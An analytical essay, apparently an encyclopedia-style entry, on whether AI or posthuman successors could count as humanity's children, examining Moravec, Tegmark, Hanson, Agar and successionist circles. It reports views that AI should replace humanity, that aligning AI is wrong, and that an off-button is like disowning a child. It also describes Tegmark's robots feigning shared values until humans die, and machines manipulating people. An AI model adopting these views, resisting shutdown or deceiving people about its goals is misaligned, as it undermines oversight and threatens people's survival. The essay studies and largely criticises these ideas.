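# Would a Humanity Transformed by AI Still Be Our Continuation? The Argument from Parents and Children

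## The question and the kinds of change it covers

Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) may one day give rise to a successor population, meaning beings who hold humanity's place after a transformation, whether they are altered humans, human minds running on computers or AI systems. Such beings could come from us and still differ radically from us in body, mind or values. Since the 1980s, some roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that present humans should regard them much as parents regard children who outgrow them. Critics answer that this comparison makes the end of humanity look like an ordinary change of generations. They also disagree about who counts as "us". The philosopher Toby Ord promises that "trillions of years lie ahead of us", but *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar, questions his use of "us". Bodies that need oxygen,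 water and food will not reach other galaxies, so whoever lives out those years may not be human in the present sense.

### One family, three routes

In one hypothetical family, Ruth grows up today without alteration, and so does her son Daniel. Doctors treat Daniel's daughter Mira as an embryo with therapies designed by an AI system. She learns several times faster than Ruth did, and at 110 she has the health of a woman of 40. Mira's son Tomas gets implants in infancy, and by adulthood much of his remembering and planning happens outside his skull. Tomas and his partner have a daughter, Isa, who never has a body. Engineers create her as software from a blend of both parents' brain records, and she grows up in a simulated house. The parents in each generation wanted children and wanted them to do well, and no one set out to end the family.

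Here the change falls between generations, since Mira has Tomas as a child rather than turning into him. But technology could also change people who are already alive. Suppose that Daniel, in old age, gets implants to support his memory and finally has his brain scanned, and a computer then runs a copy of his mind as software. This copy is called an upload, or a whole brain emulation. The upload and Daniel's great-granddaughter Isa run on the same sort of hardware, but they came about in different ways. Isa is a new person, whereas the upload remembers Ruth's kitchen and claims to be Daniel.

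People sometimes conflate preserving an existing person with creating a new one. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, relates that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner congratulated his guests on being the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, since they could upload their consciousness instead. Uploading, if it works, keeps an existing person going, whereas having a child creates someone else, so neither is a substitute for the other and a person might reasonably want both.

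In another version of the story, Mira has no children. An AI system that learned from centuries of human writing, including the family's letters, manages her affairs in her last decades and goes on running the house and the business after she dies. If this happened in every family, AI systems trained on human culture would take humanity's place without anyone having altered a human being. This is the most extreme case for the comparison with parents, because no body, genes or personal memories carry over, and culture is the only basis for calling the AI system a child. If the comparison holds for Mira's AI system, it very probably holds for Isa too. It may still hold for Isa if it fails for the AI system, and more easily for Mira herself.

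The boundary between the cases is blurry, though. If Isa's engineers took a little less from her parents' brains and a little more from a general model of human thought, and the same shift were repeated with each generation after her, at some point the family's child would be an AI system.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes all such plans, mainly distinguishes transforming our own lineage from building something new that displaces it. Torres compares the new machines to an invasive species released on an island, but treats the products of merging and uploading as extensions of ourselves (*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). Torres thinks our biological species disappears either way. Some advocates hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which ordinary humans remain alongside posthumans. Torres expects posthumans to find those humans useless and in the way,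 but someone can sincerely hold the coexistence view and reject that prediction.

### The argument, and four questions inside it

According to the argument from parents and children, good parents accept that their children will outgrow them, adopt values the parents do not share and eventually replace them, and many parents are glad of it. A successor population would be related to present humanity as children are to their parents, so present humanity should accept being outgrown and replaced by it, and might even be glad.

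Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, applies the parent-child comparison to AI as it exists now. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. The question is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that an AI system is like a child, which is the claim the argument needs to support.

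Discussions of succession tend to confuse four questions: whether the successors are the same individuals as us, whether they belong to the same kind, whether they descend from us, and whether we should welcome them. Only the first concerns numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing over time, as opposed to being similar to it. Similarity isn't sufficient for identity, since two copies of a novel can match word for word and still be two books. It isn't necessary either, since a woman of eighty is the same person she was as a baby, even though she looks nothing like she did then.

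The answer differs at different points in the story of Ruth's family. The newborn Daniel is plainly not Ruth, but he is human, he descends from her, and she is delighted with him. Generations have always died and left others behind without anyone concluding that humanity had ended, so humanity is not lost merely because its successors would be other individuals.

Daniel's upload raises the question of identity. Someone who thinks a person is a living organism will say that Daniel died and that a program now resembles him. Someone who thinks a person is a mind, held together by memory and character, may say that he is still there. If the upload is Daniel, it is not his descendant, because nobody descends from himself. Otherwise, it looks more like a very unusual child of his. Whether it belongs to humankind depends on what we mean by humankind. A biological species does not include software,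 but looser definitions might.

Isa is certainly not the same person as Ruth, and she is not human by any biological test. But her parents wanted her and raised her, and an unbroken chain of parents and children connects her to Ruth. This makes a strong case that she is Ruth's descendant, even though the case that they are the same kind of being is weak. The case for a shared kind is even weaker for Mira's AI system, and whether it is a descendant is disputed.

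Whether these successors would be our descendants is a separate question from whether we should welcome them. Imagine that Tomas's generation loses all concern for unaltered people and lets the remaining ones starve. They would be our great-grandchildren, with bodies largely like ours, and we would have good reason to dread them. Conversely, Mira's AI system might run the world kindly and well, and someone could welcome it while denying that it is anybody's child.

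Much public talk about the future of humanity is hard to interpret without knowing which question the speaker has in mind. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that Thiel immediately went on to ask for technology that lets people change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. This wish is consistent with his answer if "the human race" means a line of descent, but comes close to contradicting it if the phrase means beings of our present kind.

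### From "Mind Children" to the posthuman

The image of machines as offspring comes mostly from *Mind Children* (1988), a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec saw more than one way forward from the start. In a 1995 Wired interview, catalogued in Elon University's record of predictions, he said that we can change ourselves and can also build new children suited to the new conditions, "robot children".

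Moravec's own account of this future is less like happy family life than the book's title suggests. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) sketched four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with brainpower rising from that of a reptile to that of a human in the 2030s. Fully automated companies then do all the work. Governments tax them and pay the proceeds to humans as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Humans keep the vote, and robots, which are built to enjoy their position, never get it. Moravec called this "disenfranchised bondage" and had few qualms about it. Humans are comfortable in this scheme because they wrote the law and shaped the robots' characters, which is more control than any parent has had over a child.

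He was relaxed about the larger question. He wrote that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new, depending on one's point of view. But these are different events, since we would still be here after a transformation, whereas a successor would be somebody else who had taken over.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached the same image in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) by considering how medicine might replace worn-out organs. Surgeons can replace a heart because it is a pump. A brain is harder to replace, since a patient who exchanged hers for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make up her identity. Minsky thought that replacing worn parts of the brain one at a time might avoid this, because the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places and the remaining tissue could retrain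 the new part. Engineers would not need to copy every detail of a brain. Each new part should only have to work enough like the old one to have the same important effects on the other parts. Once every part of the body and brain had been replaced with an artificial one, we would have made ourselves into machines.

Minsky answered the question of whether machines will replace us by saying that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them", and he recommended Moravec's "mind-children" instead. This confuses surviving with leaving an heir. If part-by-part repair preserves the patient, then the machine at the end is the patient, and she needs no heir. But if the machine is her child, we can't learn from the repair story whether she survived. Scientific American's summary of Minsky's essay has the same problem, since it claims both that robots will inherit the Earth and that "we will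 then live longer", though an inheritance normally requires that somebody has died.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the discussion much of its present vocabulary. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one basic capacity, such as healthy lifespan or intellect, that goes far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Under this broad definition, Mira would be posthuman because of her health alone, even if she thought and felt exactly as Ruth does. Disputes about succession usually concern a narrower group, beings whose capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they no longer count as human by current standards. Radical enhancement, which raises human capacities far beyond what any human has had, is one way to create such beings. Uploading followed by further changes to the software may be another.

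### Who holds these views now

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI or posthumans to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella had held an earlier event on the same theme in San Francisco. In a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he described its focus as "posthuman transition" and contrasted this with AI that serves humanity forever as a tool. In New York he compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked why we should insist on being the torch if AI can carry the flame further.

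Samuel found three camps over drinks afterwards. Successionists in her narrower sense regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold AI down, or even to align it with human values. Transhumanists want some version of humanity to continue in an enhanced form, with longer lives, sharper minds and eventually uploading. Posthumanists want descendants who are no longer human at all. (In the humanities, "posthumanism" usually means a family of critiques of the idea that humans are exceptional, which the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology surveys.) A biologist at her table hoped to merge humans with AI and then let AI direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through.

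The camps disagree about what should survive, and individuals are hard to place. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that we would be the first species to design its own descendants. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes him as saying that humanity will either find a successful way to merge with digital intelligence or serve as its "biological bootloader" and fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman wanted the merger, which makes him a transhumanist in Samuel's terms. Software can keep its files private, so The Nation's further claim that uploads would share memories at a click and merge into a single hive mind does not follow from their running on a computer.

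Elon Musk has used the same image. According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting a takeover by digital minds, and Musk later said he had founded the brain-implant company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers, among them the AI critic Gary Marcus, took the post as consent to humanity's replacement. They may be right, but the post does not mention what would happen to the humans who served as the bootloader.

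It is unclear how many people think this way. Samuel calls successionism highly influential, and she saw staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the private symposium. Their attendance shows that the idea interests people at these laboratories, but it is little evidence of how many of their colleagues share it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, attended to argue that AI should remain a tool. Samuel also points to effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, whose founder, Guillaume Verdon, says he has no special allegiance to biology. Some of her evidence that powerful people have joined is thin, such as a line in a social media profile and a joking post by Altman. Shapiro (2026), who used to hold the view, describes a "growing, but still small" chorus in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*.

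An outsider could easily mistake a related attitude for successionism. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) talked to an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligence, benevolent if we are lucky, to rule over humanity permanently. He told her this was not the outcome he preferred. He was forecasting that humans would lose control but remain alive.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) offers a psychological explanation of why successionism appeals to people in the AI industry. On this account, people who build a technology they believe is dangerous feel a strain, and they relieve it with a story in which replacing humanity is good and they are the heroes. That may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't weaken the argument, since a view can be correct even if people hold it for comfort.

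One of the guests at Samuel's table, a researcher at a major AI company, told her he would not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and so, in some sense, the human spirit will live on. He welcomed these successors because he saw them as our descendants, and the only evidence he gave for that descent was their training data.

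## How the argument from parents and children works

The researcher who thought the human spirit would live on in AI systems went straight from descent to welcome. Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Parents rightly hope for children who will outlive them, differ from them and surpass them.
2. A transformed successor population would stand to present humanity, in the respects that matter, as children stand to their parents.
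3. Therefore present humanity should hope for such a population in the same way.

This is an argument from analogy, so most of the dispute is about whether the likeness in premise 2 is close enough, but premise 1 also needs some care. A mother who hopes that her son will outlive her isn't wishing for her own death. She expects to die anyway, and the alternative is that he dies first. She also doesn't want him to surpass her at everything. Few card cheats, for example, hope their sons will cheat better than they do. She hopes he will surpass her in ways that are good for him or for other people, so greater capacity alone is not something to hope for.

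The conclusion is too strong even if we grant both premises. Parents do well to have these hopes, but people who never want children do nothing wrong, so the premises support "may hope" better than "should hope". Parents also have these hopes for a child who already exists or is on the way. If successors existed and were like our children, perhaps we should wish them well. But that wouldn't show that anyone should create them, which is what defenders of succession usually want to establish.

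### Moravec's version and Tegmark's

In *Mind Children*, Moravec described the machines of the 1980s as simple creations that needed the "parental care and hovering attention of any newborn". He expected them to match us in complexity within a century and then go far beyond us. He wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". We would benefit from the machines' work for a time, until they went off to seek their fortunes as grown children do and left us, "their aged parents", to fade away.

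The argument is easiest to see in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec's synopsis of his later book *Robot*. He predicts that robots will outperform people in every essential role and could rather quickly displace us from existence. He is less alarmed than many because he considers these machines our progeny, built in our image, and "ourselves in more potent form". He sees them, like earlier generations of children, as humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He concludes that we ought to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

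Parents have no such duty to bow out. Many live another twenty-five years after they retire, contributing little economically, and a daughter who suggested that they should now make way would be a bad daughter. Moravec does allow for a comfortable retirement, in which "tame" superintelligences protect and support us for a while, as some children care for elderly parents. But he thinks the future belongs to "wild" ones beyond our constraints. So on his account, no single machine both looks after us and inherits the future, as a good child would.

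The blurb for *Robot* on AbeBooks quotes Moravec as saying that intelligent machines can be viewed as "children of our minds" because they will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values. It adds that "since they are our children, we will want them to outdistance us". That conclusion follows only if the machines share our goals and values, and Moravec gives little reason to expect that of the wild ones.

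In *Life 3.0*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2017) presents the idea as one of several possible futures, without recommending it. In this scenario, which he calls "Descendants", AI systems replace humans but give us a graceful exit. They offer every human an adorable robotic child with superb social skills, who learns from its human parents, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. Meanwhile, a global one-child policy gradually phases humans out. The AI systems treat people so well until the end that the last humans think themselves the most fortunate generation ever. Tegmark observes that people have always known that they and their friends will die, and he concludes that the only change is what their descendants will be like.

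The one-child policy is another change. If every couple has one child, each generation is half the size of the one before, and eight billion people shrink to a handful in about thirty generations, or roughly nine hundred years. Nobody has to die early, but many people have fewer children than they want. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, summarizes the scenario in a sentence that includes the graceful exit and the proud parents but omits the policy. Tegmark thinks the policy may be unnecessary, since birth rates might fall far enough on their own if people are rich and well entertained. In that case the comparison with parents fits badly for a different reason, because most of the last humans would have lost interest in raising children.

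Tegmark also raises doubts about his own scenario. The robotic children might only pretend to share our values and put off their real plans until we have died happy. No humans would then be left to enforce any guarantee about their conduct. Ordinary parents can't enforce much after they die either, but they know roughly what human adults turn out to be like because they have watched many other people's children grow up. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent robots, and a robot clever enough to win a family's love could probably do so whatever its real goals were.

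### Three things a parent may hope for

Parents hope for several things at once. Ruth wants Daniel to be healthy and happy for his own sake. She would also like him to carry on something of hers, such as her language, her cooking or her sense of what is fair. And she wants a relationship with him in which they know and love each other for as long as she lives.

People can have one of these without the others. A woman who gives up her son for adoption may hope all her life that he is well, without expecting to meet him or find anything of herself in him. A violin maker can pass on his craft to an apprentice he dislikes. A man may have lunch with his parents every Sunday after rejecting everything they believe.

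Writers on succession appeal to different hopes. Moravec is mostly concerned with carrying something on. The last humans in Tegmark's scenario do get an affectionate relationship, and they die believing, perhaps falsely, that their values will live on. Sutton appeals to the child's own good when he asks about the off button, since a decent parent doesn't see a disobedient child as a faulty appliance. Fuller suggests in *How to Keep Our Dignity While Ceding Human Preeminence* that if we befriend intelligent machines and give them the rights of persons, they might "honor their fathers and mothers", which is a hope for a relationship. In his own scenario, though, the first owners unplug robots that refuse orders and sell them for parts.

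We think badly of a father who cares only whether his son takes over the firm. Good parents put the child's own good first, and would rather have a happy son who has forgotten the family trade than a miserable one who practises it. Anyone who wants us to feel towards our successors as good parents feel towards their children should therefore be able to say what would make the successors' lives go well for them, not only that they would keep our libraries and finish our projects. Even showing that their lives would go well would not show that we ought to create them, unless making happy beings is good in itself, which excellent parents need not believe.

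### How like children the successors would be

Ordinary parenthood has at least seven features that might matter to the comparison. Altered humans such as Mira share most of them. Software people such as Isa, whom engineers create from her parents' brain records, share fewer, and AI systems fewer still. (Daniel's upload doesn't belong in the comparison, since it may simply be Daniel.)

| Feature | Altered humans | Software people from brain records | AI systems |
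|---|---|---|---|
| Origin in particular parents | Yes | Yes, through the records | No, in the writing of millions and the work of engineers |
| Years of care | Yes | Yes, if they mature slowly | Training, mostly by companies |
| Overlapping lives | Yes | Yes, perhaps at very different speeds | Yes, perhaps at very different speeds |
| Shared human nature | Largely | Perhaps in mind, not in body | Only what culture supplies |
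| A good of their own | Yes | Yes, if software can be conscious | Unknown |
| Replacing only those who would die anyway | Depends on how the change happens | Depends on how the change happens | Depends on how the change happens |
| A part for every family | If everyone can get the treatment | If everyone can get the technology | Not as companies now build them |

Coming from us gives us little reason to be proud of something, since plastic waste comes from us too. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) appeals to a particular kind of origin. He writes that humans have two forms of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other passed from mind to mind by example, language, books and, recently, machines. Intelligent machines would continue the cultural kind. (The economist Robin Hanson goes further and calls AI systems literally our descendants, but the argument from parents only requires them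 to be like descendants.) Even so, an AI system that learns from human culture inherits from everybody at once, while Ruth's pride in Daniel depends on the relationship between the two of them. Her pride in an AI system would be more like pride in her country's football team.

The comparison has been most useful in practice for thinking about care. Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI may turn out dangerous because we are bad at parenting it, and that researchers should learn from people who have thought hard about raising children. They draw on writing about marginalized families, including queer families and those with disabled children, because these parents often expect a child to differ from them. They write that children are human but "also other to us", and that a good parent nurtures the difference.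 They are also wary of control, quoting June Jordan's remark that parents hold a power over children that would be "unspeakably tyrannical in any other context". They conclude that developers should consider what a system learns from an unjust world and ask when switching it off becomes a moral question, but none of this implies that humans should make way for AI.

Croeser and Eckersley also point out that a child who learns a lesson remains mostly or entirely the same person, but engineers who retrain a neural network with new data or a new structure may discard what the earlier model had acquired. It then isn't clear that the same individual has learned anything. If a developer keeps replacing faulty models with better ones, no single individual has been growing up. Mira has none of these problems, and Isa would avoid them if her parents let her learn by living instead of editing her.

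Overlapping lives matter because they make a relationship possible, but living at the same time isn't enough for one. Minsky imagined mind-children who think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute might seem as long to them as a year does to us. To such a child, a half-hour breakfast with its parents would feel like about sixty years. It could run a slow part of itself to be with them while the rest did other things, but the parents would then know only a small part of their child.

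Shared human nature helps parents see what is good for a child. Ruth knows without asking that Daniel needs sleep, friends and something to be good at. She could still guess much of this for Mira. With an AI system, she would first have to ask whether it feels anything at all. An AI system without consciousness might still descend from us, as French descends from Latin, but a parent could not hope that its life goes well for it, just as one cannot hope this for French.

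Whether successors replace only people who would have died anyway depends on how the change happens, not on what the successors are made of. Altered humans could kill the unaltered, and AI systems could wait a thousand years without killing anyone. Tegmark says that his Descendants scenario is remarkably similar to one in which AI systems conquer and kill everyone, because over billions of years the only difference is how the last generations of humans fare. He is right about the long run, but he understates that difference, which may be billions of killings. The comparison with parents might excuse a peaceful decline of humanity, but it can't excuse those killings, since even the most devoted parents don't let their children murder them.

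Howey, in *Like Unto Children*, expects that we will one day be convinced that the lives of machines matter more than our own, and that letting them go on in our place will feel natural. Many parents do put their child's life before their own. It still matters who makes the sacrifice. A father who runs into a burning house to save his daughter is admirable, but he has no right to make his neighbours go in.

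Ordinarily, no one designs the whole of the next generation. Millions of couples each contribute a child or two, and people without children contribute as teachers, aunts and voters. But a small number of companies make AI systems, and people who want no part in creating them live among them anyway. In an interview with the journalist Charles Platt, excerpted by Elon University, Moravec answered that the market gives people a choice. They can buy a housecleaning robot or not, then upgrade to one that learns, then perhaps to one that claims to be conscious. But a family buys a housecleaning robot to clean the floor, not to decide who should inherit the Earth, and their refusal to buy one would not change who does. Tegmark's robotic children would give more people a part in shaping the next generation, because each of them learns from a particular human and takes on that person's values.

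Overall, the likeness is close for Mira, fairly close for Isa and weak for present AI systems. The argument therefore works best for the successors most people would find least alarming. People who use the argument more ambitiously need it to work for AI systems, so they would have to show that the missing features don't matter or that future systems will have them.

### Agar's objection

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, accepts that posthuman children might live well but denies that we must want them. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) answers a question from the philosopher John Danaher about genetic changes made before birth. He agrees that adults who undergo radical enhancement may lose their earlier plans and attachments, whereas a child who is posthuman from the start has no earlier ones to lose. He adds that being posthuman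 is not objectively inferior, but he sees nothing wrong with preferring human children. Some people may be content with children who will predictably find them "contemptibly primitive", while others will see this as an obstacle to a worthwhile relationship between parent and child. Agar makes an exception for cases where having posthuman children is the only way to avoid an apocalypse.

Agar's objection concerns only the hope for a relationship. A parent could accept everything he writes and still hope for the child's own good. Many parents of nineteenth-century emigrants had this hope when they saw a son off at the harbour, knowing they would probably never meet again. Agar also doesn't say that anyone must prefer human children. He needs to show only that a reasonable person may prefer them, which would defeat the claim that everyone should hope for posthuman successors.

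His example, John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos* (1957), is weaker than his argument. In the novel, women in an English village bear golden-eyed children with linked minds. The children force people to act against their will, and some villagers die as a result. The villagers' failure to love them may be due more to fear than to any difference in intelligence.

The best answer to Agar comes from real families. For *Far from the Tree* (2012), the writer Andrew Solomon interviewed more than three hundred families whose children differed greatly from their parents, including children who were deaf, had autism or schizophrenia, were musical prodigies, or had committed serious crimes. Solomon distinguishes "vertical" identities, such as a language or an ethnicity, which parents usually hand down, from "horizontal" ones, which a child shares with peers but not with the parents. Hearing parents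 of a deaf child may have to learn a new language and accept that she belongs partly to a community they can never fully join. Many of the parents Solomon met had come to be grateful for lives they would once have done anything to avoid. If parents can love children this different from themselves, a parent who rules out a posthuman child in advance may be underestimating her ability to love one.

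There is reason to doubt that Solomon's evidence settles the matter, partly because families who agree to long interviews are probably not typical. A stronger reason is that the evidence only shows how parents can come to feel after they have a child. These parents learned to love the children they had, and most would not have exchanged them for easier ones. It doesn't follow that they should have set out to have such children, or that they would have been wrong to hope for a child more like themselves.

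The gap is also of a different kind. Hearing parents of a deaf child can learn to sign, and a prodigy's mother can at least listen to the music. But a parent couldn't learn to follow a child who thinks in ways that no human brain can, so the child would always have to do all the translating. Perhaps it would do so gladly, as people do for a mother with dementia, but they usually have decades of shared life to draw on. Moravec (1993) described how the roles might reverse in *The Age of Robots*, where superintelligent companies model human psychology so well that they steer their customers with subtle cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". Toddlers can have a loving relationship with adults, but it isn't the one that parents hope to have with their grown children.

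So the strength of the argument depends heavily on how wide the gap between parent and child is and when it opens. Mira learns several times faster than Ruth, but she was once a small child who needed her shoes tied, and Daniel had twenty years to get to know her. Solomon's families give her parents good reason for confidence, but they give much less to the parents of a child who is beyond all human understanding by its first birthday.

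### Clarke's "Childhood's End" as a test case

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), humanity's successors are literally its children. Aliens called the Overlords have ended war and poverty on Earth. George and Jean Greggson's young son begins to dream of distant planets, and their baby daughter shakes her rattle without touching it. Soon young children everywhere change in the same way. They stop responding to their parents and act as a single mind, and the Overlords move them to a continent of their own. No more human children are born. The remaining adults die over the following decades, some by suicide. The children then join a cosmic intelligence called the Overmind, consuming the Earth as they leave. The leader of the Overlords tells the parents that they will not think of these beings as human, and that the parents will be right.

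The Greggsons' case is about as close to parenthood as it could be in origin and care, since the children are their own and they have fed them and put them to bed. The change involves every family with a young child, and the children far surpass their parents. Yet no reasonable reader expects the Greggsons to be proud, and their grief seems fitting.

The three parental hopes explain why. The relationship is over, because the children no longer notice their parents. Nothing the parents cared about continues in a form they could recognise. The hope for the children's own good is also in doubt, because it isn't clear that there is still a boy or a girl whose life could go well. Something magnificent exists, but the Greggsons' daughter may have ceased to exist when it began, in which case her parents have lost a child rather than raised a successor.

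A defender of the transformation could answer that the Greggsons' grief is natural but short-sighted, because humanity has given rise to something greater than itself. Even the Overlords, who can never join the Overmind, envy it. The Greggsons might accept all of this and feel awe at the Overmind, as one might at a supernova, and still have no reason to feel the gladness that parents feel when a child does well.

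The AI system that looked after Mira in her old age might be conscious, remember her fondly and try to run her business as she would have wished. Many people would then rather leave the world to it than to Clarke's children, even though it has no biological parents and did not grow up in her house. If they are right, parentage is not what makes a parent's hopes fitting. The respects that matter in premise 2 are those that bear on the hopes themselves, so proving that a successor is our descendant does not establish most of what the argument needs.

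### A child is not its parent

Suppose that all these difficulties disappear, and some successor population resembles our children in every respect that matters. We could then hope that its members live well, and take pride in whatever we had done for them. But we would not survive in them. Ruth dies, and Daniel's being alive and happy doesn't make her any less dead. If she wanted to go on living, a son was never a way to get that, however much comfort he was to her. (An infant who grows up is a different case, since the infant and the adult are one person.)

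Defenders of succession sometimes reply that this problem isn't special to AI. *A gentle apocalypse*, an online essay about humanity giving way to its creations, argues that our biological children are no more a continuation of us than an AI would be. This is correct about individual people, since neither a daughter nor a machine keeps a parent in existence. But children and AIs could still differ in whether they continue humanity. Humanity continues through Ruth's death and Daniel's birth because Daniel is human. The dispute is about whether humanity would still exist after AI systems had replaced everyone, and the fact that parents die doesn't help settle it.

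Howey writes that machines could continue our collective existence "by proxy", just as our children do. But a proxy acts for someone who is absent, so people who exist only by proxy do not exist, just as a shareholder who sends a proxy to a meeting has not attended it. Moravec makes a stronger claim with the phrase "ourselves in more potent form", but the comparison with children doesn't support it, because no parent thinks that her daughter is herself in more potent form. He would need a separate argument that a person or a species can persist through such a change, and if he had one, we would not need an heir, just as Minsky's repaired patient does not.

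The difficulty is greater when the comparison is between whole populations. When a parent in an ordinary family dies, humanity carries on. In premise 2, however, humanity is the parent and the successor population is the child. Because parents die and their children live on without them, the comparison, taken literally, implies that humanity ends and leaves an heir.

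## What makes something our descendant

Successors must descend from us to be humanity's heirs in the way children are, but people mean different things by descent. People usually count Ruth's biological children and grandchildren as her descendants, though her family would also count an adopted son. Hanson uses a much wider sense, drawn from evolutionary theory, in which AI systems are already our descendants.

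### Biological reproduction

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from a common-sense account of reproduction, in which specific existing individuals are mainly responsible for producing a new individual of the same kind, broadly understood. This distinguishes having a child from growing and from making waste or artifacts. Mira and Tomas easily count as offspring on this account, but present AI systems don't, because no specific people are their parents and they are not the same kind of thing as the people who wrote their training text.

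Isa is harder to classify. She has two definite parents and may well be a person, but no part of their bodies went into her. Piotrowska (2017), in *Is ‘Assisted Reproduction’ Reproduction?*, argues that this matters. A baby in the street who happened to have the same genes as you would not be your child. An adopted man who finds his father's identical twin has not found his father, even if a DNA test can't tell the two apart. Both cases lack the right history. Building on work by Jim Griesemer, Piotrowska requires that parts of the parent become parts of the child, that these parts help the child develop the capacity to reproduce, and that the parts or their descendants pass to the next generation. A photocopy is not the offspring of the original, because no part of the original ends up in it. By this standard, Isa is not her parents' offspring either.

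Godfrey-Smith rejects the requirement of shared matter. A retrovirus such as HIV gets an infected cell to copy the viral genes into the cell's DNA, and the cell then builds new viruses from its own materials. The new viruses needn't contain any part of the old one, yet retroviruses reproduce and evolve. If he is right, Isa can be her parents' offspring after all. Piotrowska also accepts that, by Griesemer's standard, the parents of an infertile child have not reproduced. Those parents still have a child, so a concept that suits the study of evolution may not tell us who belongs to a family.

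### Adoption

An adopted son has neither his parents' genes nor any part of their bodies, but he is still their son, and he can fulfil everything parents hope for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* contrasts genetic accounts, on which biology determines who is morally a parent, with intentional accounts, on which biology matters less. Adoption strongly supports the intentional accounts.

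Ancestry can still matter to the child. Velleman, in *Family History*, points to adoptees who go to great lengths to find their biological families, out of what they describe as a deep need. Haslanger (2009), writing as an adoptive mother in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, disputes the moral weight Velleman gives to biological ties. But even if Velleman is right about what adoptees need, their adoptive parents are no less their parents.

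Adoption helps the case for AI less than it seems to, because an adopted child is already human. It shows how someone could become Ruth's child without inheriting her genes, but not how something could become humanity's child without inheriting any human's genes. Raising an animal as a human is a closer test. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases, but if she had grown up and had young, nobody would have called them humanity's descendants.

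A defender of AI succession could reply that something becomes our descendant by picking up our culture. Gua was cared for like a child but picked up very little human culture, whereas AI systems pick up a great deal of it despite receiving little care.

### Hanson's general account

Hanson wrote *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* in reply to people who think AI systems can't really be descendants because they have no DNA. He answers that he is using "descendant" literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. Selection makes things more common if they tend to cause similar later things that have the same tendency, and the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. DNA is one way this happens, and culture is another.

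Hanson accepts some odd results. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the moving pebbles are your descendants. They aren't valuable, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. An avalanche or a nuclear explosion lasts longer but also ends. A computer virus that copies itself is a descendant too, and a more valuable one if it can alter its copies, since the line may then last longer. A novel resembles its author in some respects and may lead other people to write similar novels. Those people and their books are also descendants, although novels depend on humans to reproduce. Hanson values advanced AI much more highly, because it inherits almost everything in our culture that it can and its line could continue indefinitely.

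Hanson's definition even counts a thing's later stages as its descendants. Ruth at eighty is a descendant of Ruth at twenty, and Daniel's upload is Daniel's descendant whether or not it is Daniel. So we can't tell whether something is us or an heir by showing that it is our descendant in this sense.

According to Hanson, the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AI systems will do well by these criteria, but a human baby does better on most of them. A baby can learn our culture and also has our DNA. It would die within days without care, and it rarely endangers other people's children. AI systems that displaced human children would do very badly on the harm criterion. They have a clear advantage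 only in spreading, since software can run where people can't breathe, and it is unclear why that should make them more deserving. Parents often give the most help to the child least able to manage alone. Hanson's last criterion makes more sense for someone who wants to promote their "influence on the universe", as he puts it, than for someone who loves their children.

### Objections to Hanson

One reader commented under Hanson's post that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way. But his usage has respectable precedents. In 1966 the biologist George Williams defined a gene as hereditary information that selection acts on strongly enough relative to its rate of change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Such information need not be in DNA. Ten years later Richard Dawkins coined "meme" for a unit of culture that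 spreads by imitation. Researchers have since largely abandoned the study of memes as a separate approach, though other theories of cultural evolution have kept some of its ideas.

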